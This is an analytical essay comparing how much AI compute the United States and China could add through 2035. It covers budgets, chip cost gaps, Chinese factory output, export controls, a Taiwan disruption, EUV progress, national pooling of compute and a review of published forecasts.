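With 2026 budgets and chip prices, the United States could buy about 13 times as much new compute each year as China. Higher Chinese spending or cheaper Chinese chips would narrow this gap in buying power, but China's factories could not make most of the extra chips before 2030. The loss of Taiwan's chip factories could change the balance sooner, as could an end to export controls combined with a very large rise in Chinese spending. If China pooled its chips, it could also have the world's largest single AI project while trailing in total compute.

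### What the money would buy

If factories could fill every order, the production equation would reduce to budgets and unit costs:

US additions ÷ Chinese additions = (US spending ÷ Chinese spending) × (Chinese unit cost ÷ US unit cost)

The China Finance 40 Forum team estimates 2026 AI spending at $840 billion in the United States and $220 billion in China, according to The Korea Times. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

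($840 billion ÷ $220 billion) × 3.4 ≈ 13

The same team finds an eightfold gap when it counts only the capital spending of large technology companies. That would double the American lead in new compute:

8 × 3.4 ≈ 27

To match American purchases at this cost gap, which is 3.375 before rounding, China would need a far larger budget:

$840 billion × 3.375 ≈ $2.8 trillion a year

That is about 13% of China's GDP, whereas investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5%. The next table shows how many times as much compute as China the United States would add each year if Chinese spending or the cost gap changed. The last row gives the budget China would need to add as much as the United States.

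| Chinese spending | Cost gap of 3.4 | Cost gap of 1.4 | No cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $220 billion (present) | 13 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| $440 billion (doubled) | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| $840 billion (equal to the US) | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Budget needed to match the US | $2.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $840 billion |

A gap of 1.4 roughly fits Huawei's older 910C, which had a full-cost gap of about 1.3 in September, plus a little for weaker software. It also roughly fits the Nvidia servers that Chinese companies rent abroad, which cost about 1.3 times as much as a B300 running in the United States. The last column corresponds to chip prices at the start of 2026, when the 910C and the B300 cost about the same per H100e. At those prices, matching the United States would take 3.9% of China's GDP, which is huge but within the historical range.

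All these figures are calculated as if every dollar went to chips. If both countries spent half their money on buildings and power instead, each would get half as many chips and the ratio would stay the same. It matters more that China's total includes $60 billion for training and running models, which the US total does not. Without that money, the spending ratio rises to 5.3 and the United States adds about 18 times as much compute as China.

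The cost gap is at least as uncertain, because Epoch AI had to assume a price for the 950DT. In 8-bit arithmetic, the gap is 2.25 at that assumed price and the American lead falls to about 9 to 1, but the lead is about 16 to 1 at the price Huawei quoted in September.

### What Chinese factories could supply

China can reach these ratios only if someone can make the chips its budget would buy. If American companies spend half of their $840 billion on chips at $17,600 per H100e, they add about 24 million H100e in 2026. A cautious figure for 2028 is 70 million H100e, which is 70% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. It excludes Google's and Amazon's own chips. The next table compares these additions with forecasts of Chinese output.

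| Year and forecast of Chinese output | China (H100e) | United States (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Huawei only (Epoch AI) | 0.88 million | 24 million | 27 to 1 |
| 2028, all chips with Chinese HBM (from Epoch AI's model) | 1.5 million | 70 million | 47 to 1 |
| 2028, all Chinese chips (UBS) | 5.5 million | 70 million | 13 to 1 |
| 2030, Huawei in Epoch AI's optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 70 million, if growth stopped after 2028 | 4 or 6 to 1 |

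In 2026, Chinese factories could not make enough chips for any of the nine combinations of budget and cost. Even the 13 to 1 ratio requires 1.85 million H100e, twice Huawei's output. China does somewhat better in practice because it also buys, smuggles and rents Nvidia chips.

If UBS's forecast is right, Chinese factories could make enough chips for the 13 to 1 ratio by 2028. The other eight combinations would require at least 11 million H100e a year, twice that forecast, so they are very unlikely before 2030 without foreign chips. Equal additions would require 70 million a year, about three times what Nvidia will ship worldwide this year. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 would allow the ratios of 6.4 and 5.3 to 1, but only if American additions stopped growing in 2028.

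Doubling the Chinese budget to $440 billion in 2027 would therefore add few Chinese-made chips until new memory lines and factories opened around 2030.

### If the United States lifted its export controls

Lifting the export controls would let Chinese companies buy chips from the same factories as American ones, at nearly the same price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* examines a limited version of this case, in which Nvidia sells China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance at half its price. IFP estimates that a training cluster built from B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

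($840 billion ÷ $220 billion) × 1.2 ≈ 4.6

The American lead in new compute would shrink from 13:1 to less than 5:1 without China spending more. If China also matched the American budget, the lead would be only 20%, or would disappear if Nvidia sold China the B300 itself. China would not draw level before 2030 through spending alone in any other case.

In a shortage, these gains would reduce American purchases. If the factories could make only 24 million H100e for the two countries together, and each country spent half its total budget on chips, competition would push the price to about $22,000 per H100e. The United States would then get 19 million H100e. China would get 5 million, which is nearly six times Huawei's output for the year.

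In December 2025, McGuire modelled a smaller loosening of US export controls, in which Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would have given China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But by April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, partly because Beijing was blocking the chip. Even if the United States lifted its controls entirely, China's gain would depend on how many chips its government let in.

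### If American investment fell by half

If American spending fell to $420 billion, the United States would still add about 6.4 times as much compute as China, the same ratio as if Chinese spending doubled instead. If both changes happened in the same year, the two countries would spend nearly the same amount, but the United States would add 3.2 times as much compute because its compute costs less.

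American additions might fall by less than half at first. Nvidia's production, research and other operating costs are only about a third of its revenue, so it could halve its prices and still make a profit. Its shareholders would then bear much of the slump, and the number of chips sold would fall less than spending. The lasting damage would come from TSMC and the memory makers postponing new factories, which would leave American companies with fewer chips to buy two to four years later. Nvidia would also press harder for permission to sell its unsold chips to China.

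A loss of confidence in AI could spread to China, where companies also have weak finances. According to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), Logan Wright of Rhodium Group told the New York Times that limits on financing "will be probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run. The chip shortage looks more important now, but Wright's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories made enough chips to meet demand.

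### If Taiwan stopped making chips

A war, blockade or earthquake that closed TSMC's Taiwanese factories could put China ahead in new compute within months. American designers would lose most of their logic dies and much of their packaging, while Chinese factories would keep running if they could still get foreign materials and spare parts. A reader of the 2025 essay *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, objected that it left out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which "all bets would be off".

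A fairly small factory elsewhere could keep the United States ahead of Huawei. A TSMC wafer holds about 65 large dies. If 60% of them work and a fifth of the finished packages fail, the wafer yields about 15 B300s, or 35 H100e of compute.

880,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 25,000 wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month

That many wafers would match Huawei's entire 2026 output. Matching UBS's forecast for all Chinese companies in 2028 would take about 13,000 wafers a month. TSMC already makes Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but they are useless without packaging. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

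The existing stock would keep the United States ahead for longer. At the present growth rate, the world will have about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's shares by location, about 36 million of those would be in the United States and 5 million in China. Suppose American companies could then buy no more chips, while Chinese factories made 2 million H100e in 2027, 5 million in 2028, 9 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, which is close to the most optimistic forecasts. China would catch up around the end of 2030. Any output from Arizona or South Korea would delay that date, as would a wartime ban on selling chipmaking materials to China.

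### If China mastered EUV lithography

The Chinese government wants chips from its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototype by 2028, but mass production normally takes much longer. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate the time to mass production in two ways.

The first method uses the time the whole industry took to develop EUV, which was 23 years from the founding of a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. If China's serious effort began between 2015 and 2021, it would reach the same stage between 2038 and 2044 at that pace. The second method compares China's machines with ASML's earlier ones. The forecasters think the prototype in Shenzhen resembles ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 or 2008, which implies commercial production between 2037 and 2039. For Chinese deep ultraviolet (DUV)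 machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

China could beat these dates by skipping ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to use xenon in the light source before it settled on tin droplets. It could save more time by using stolen designs, and by using AI systems to write software or run simulations. But China's suppliers started far behind ASML's. Even for the older DUV machines, Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings.

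One company's history is weak evidence, and the DUV dates already look too late. The forecasters assumed that China's most advanced DUV machine was a 28-nanometre prototype, but Reuters has since reported that Shanghai Aishengna is making immersion machines in small numbers. Those machines have not yet been proven in large-scale 7-nanometre production, which is the forecast's milestone.

An early breakthrough would also have a limited effect. SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's, so closing that gap would roughly double the compute on each piece of silicon. That would reduce a 13 to 1 American lead in new compute to about 6.5 to 1. To narrow the lead further, China would need more memory, more wafers or better designs.

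### If the contest lasted into the mid-2030s

The United States' position will be strongest over the next few years. AI Futures Project accepted in 2025 that China would be well placed if the decisive advances in AI came in the 2030s. It thought weak export controls could let the American compute lead shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strong enforcement could preserve a large lead until 2035 or later. The 2030 date now looks too early, because even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, the United States has several times as much compute as China that year.

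A simple calculation shows what China would need to draw level in yearly additions by 2035, starting from UBS's figure of about 13 to 1 in 2028:

13^(1/7) ≈ 1.44

Chinese output would have to grow each year by a factor 1.44 times that of American purchases, for seven years. If American purchases grew 1.7-fold a year, roughly the pace that Romeo Dean's forecast implied for the years after 2027, Chinese output would have to grow 2.4-fold a year. If American purchases grew only 1.25-fold a year, Chinese output would have to grow 1.8-fold. Even that would match the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2028 to 2030, and China would have to sustain it for all seven years.

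American growth could well slow that much. Europe 2031 forecasts that the growth of world AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines. Electricity would also become a bigger obstacle in the United States than in China. By then China could have its own DUV machines and a much larger memory industry. These would reduce the cost gap, so China's greater room for spending would matter more.

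Slower growth can also help the United States keep its lead in total compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, so a country that takes the lead in new chips soon leads in total. At 1.25-fold growth, only 20% is that new, so if China began adding more compute each year than the United States in 2035, it could need several more years to overtake the American total, though old American chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

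### Pooling compute in one project

American compute is spread across many developers, so no single project can use more than a fraction of it. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. Google DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of Google's roughly 5 million H100e, or a little under 2.5 million.

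| Actual or imaginary project, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | just under 2.5 million |
| China, pooling everything including rented chips | 2.8 million |
| China, pooling two thirds of that | 1.9 million |
| China, pooling only chips inside the country | 1.8 million |
| United States, pooling everything | about 14 million |

On ChinaTalk's central estimate, if the Chinese government had pooled all the country's compute at the end of 2025, it would have had the largest AI project in the world, even though China had about a fifth as much compute as the United States. The government would have needed 61% of China's compute to match OpenAI and almost 90% to match DeepMind. At the low end of ChinaTalk's range for China's total, 1.8 million H100e, the pooled project would have been smaller than DeepMind.

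In 2025, AI Futures Project reached a less favorable result for China. It assumed China had 15% of the world's compute and put two thirds of it into one national project, starting in 2026. That project would have 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. The group called its assumptions conservative because they had China pooling nearly all the compute it could and the United States pooling hardly any.

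The chips belong to companies that use many of them to serve customers, so pooling them in a national project would mean shutting down or shrinking popular services. The chips are also of many types, from Ascends to Nvidia's H20, and are spread across many sites. The Horinger campus, one of China's largest, holds about 3% of the total. The Chinese government also can't simply take over servers in Malaysia or Japan, and the November rule on rented compute may remove many of them. By late 2026, China had announced plans for a national network of data centres, but no public evidence pointed to a single national project of the kind AI Futures Project imagined.

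The advantage would also fade if the United States kept adding compute 13 times as fast as China. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute doubled and OpenAI kept the same share of American compute, China could not match OpenAI even with all of its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest system of 2030 will cost $200 billion if past trends continue. That is nearly as much as China is spending on AI this year, and Chinese hardware with the same performance would cost more.

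The US government could respond by pooling American compute too. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that an American national project could bring the growth in compute forward by about two years. The United States has about five times China's compute, so it could match all of China's by pooling a fifth of its own. But the government would probably have to anticipate a Chinese project, since Google, OpenAI and their rivals have little reason to merge on their own.

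### Published forecasts of national shares

Forecasters have rarely published whole scenarios for national compute, and their estimates use different units. The last column in the following table converts shares measured in gigawatts by assuming that each watt in China delivers 40% as much computing as a watt elsewhere.

| Forecast | United States | China | Approximate US lead in computing power |
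|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (2025), for 2024 to 2027 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project's later figures, for 2026 | 87% | 11% | 20 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project's later figures, for 2030 | 84% | 16% | 13 to 1 |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | just under 70% | 15% | 12 to 1 |
| Anthropic, if the US tightens its controls | no share given | no share given | 11 to 1 |

The first row assumes that Chinese smuggling continues at about the same rate and that growth in Chinese output only keeps China's share steady. Dean, whose forecast accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, used a slightly lower Chinese share of 12%. He expected each of the two or three largest American developers to have 15% to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027.

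Europe 2031 relayed the later figures from work that AI Futures Project had not yet published. The figures appear to be in gigawatts, and they leave no compute for any other country by 2030. Europe 2031 rejects that part, citing announced projects of more than 20 gigawatts in places such as the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea. The two forecasts give China nearly the same share but differ on whether American companies will put their chips at home or abroad. That difference matters more for European planning than for comparing the United States and China.

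AI Futures Project now expects China to gain ground slowly, with its share in gigawatts rising from 11% to 16% in the later figures. McGuire expects China to lose ground in production, with Huawei's output falling from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both could be right for a while, because China's share of all compute also depends on imports, rentals and Chinese companies other than Huawei.

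Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures, and China does not lead in compute in either. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls, and China gets the equivalent of America's 2028 models only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington does nothing, and Chinese models stay a few months behind with the help of rented, smuggled and licensed American chips. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies could overtake American ones, but their models remain behind in both scenarios.

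These forecasts rely on overlapping evidence. Anthropic takes the 4% and 2% figures from an analysis of the Huawei and Nvidia roadmaps that matches McGuire's, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. McGuire and Anthropic also share a purpose, since McGuire's title calls for keeping the controls and Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls restrict. AI Futures Project argued in 2025 for much stricter enforcement, although it worried mainly about losing control of AI and preferred an agreement with China. Europe 2031 calls for more data centres in Europe. These positions don't make the numbers wrong, and Epoch AI, which is less directly involved in the policy debate, gets a similar result for Huawei.

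### How the early forecasts compare with 2026

Forecasters in 2025 mostly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Epoch AI cited reports that year of a target of 400,000 Ascend 910 chips, and McGuire used the same number as his middle case. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000, which matches McGuire's aggressive case of double the highest public estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's two cases of 1 million and 2 million.

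Huawei's plans also changed. In 2025, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI now expects only 430,000 910Cs but nearly twice as many chips in total, because Huawei found a way to use slower memory in the 950PR.

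These errors in chip counts hardly affected the ratio. McGuire expected Huawei's compute in 2026 to be under 3% of Nvidia's in his middle case and 4% in his aggressive one. Epoch AI's current estimate is 3.8%. When a company starts so far behind, even doubling its output changes the ratio by only a percentage point or two.

The forecast of spending was less accurate. McGuire cited a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies, which were spending seven times as much as their Chinese rivals, would spend nine times as much by 2027 because Chinese spending would stagnate. Rhodium Group expects the infrastructure spending of 13 listed Chinese companies to rise 103% in 2026, and puts the ratio of American to Chinese spending that year below 6 to 1. Chinese companies could not get all the chips they wanted, but they still spent more, partly because they bought Nvidia cards that complied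 with the export rules and partly because they paid higher prices.

The American lead in AI compute is also larger than AI Futures Project forecast. It expected the United States to have 75% and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supported those shares with a separate dataset in 2025, though such data cover only the systems that outsiders know about. Epoch AI's count by location in October 2026 gives 72% and about 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese models trail American ones by three to six months through 2028. The actual lag in 2026 is slightly longer, at six and a half or seven months, as one would expect with a larger compute gap.
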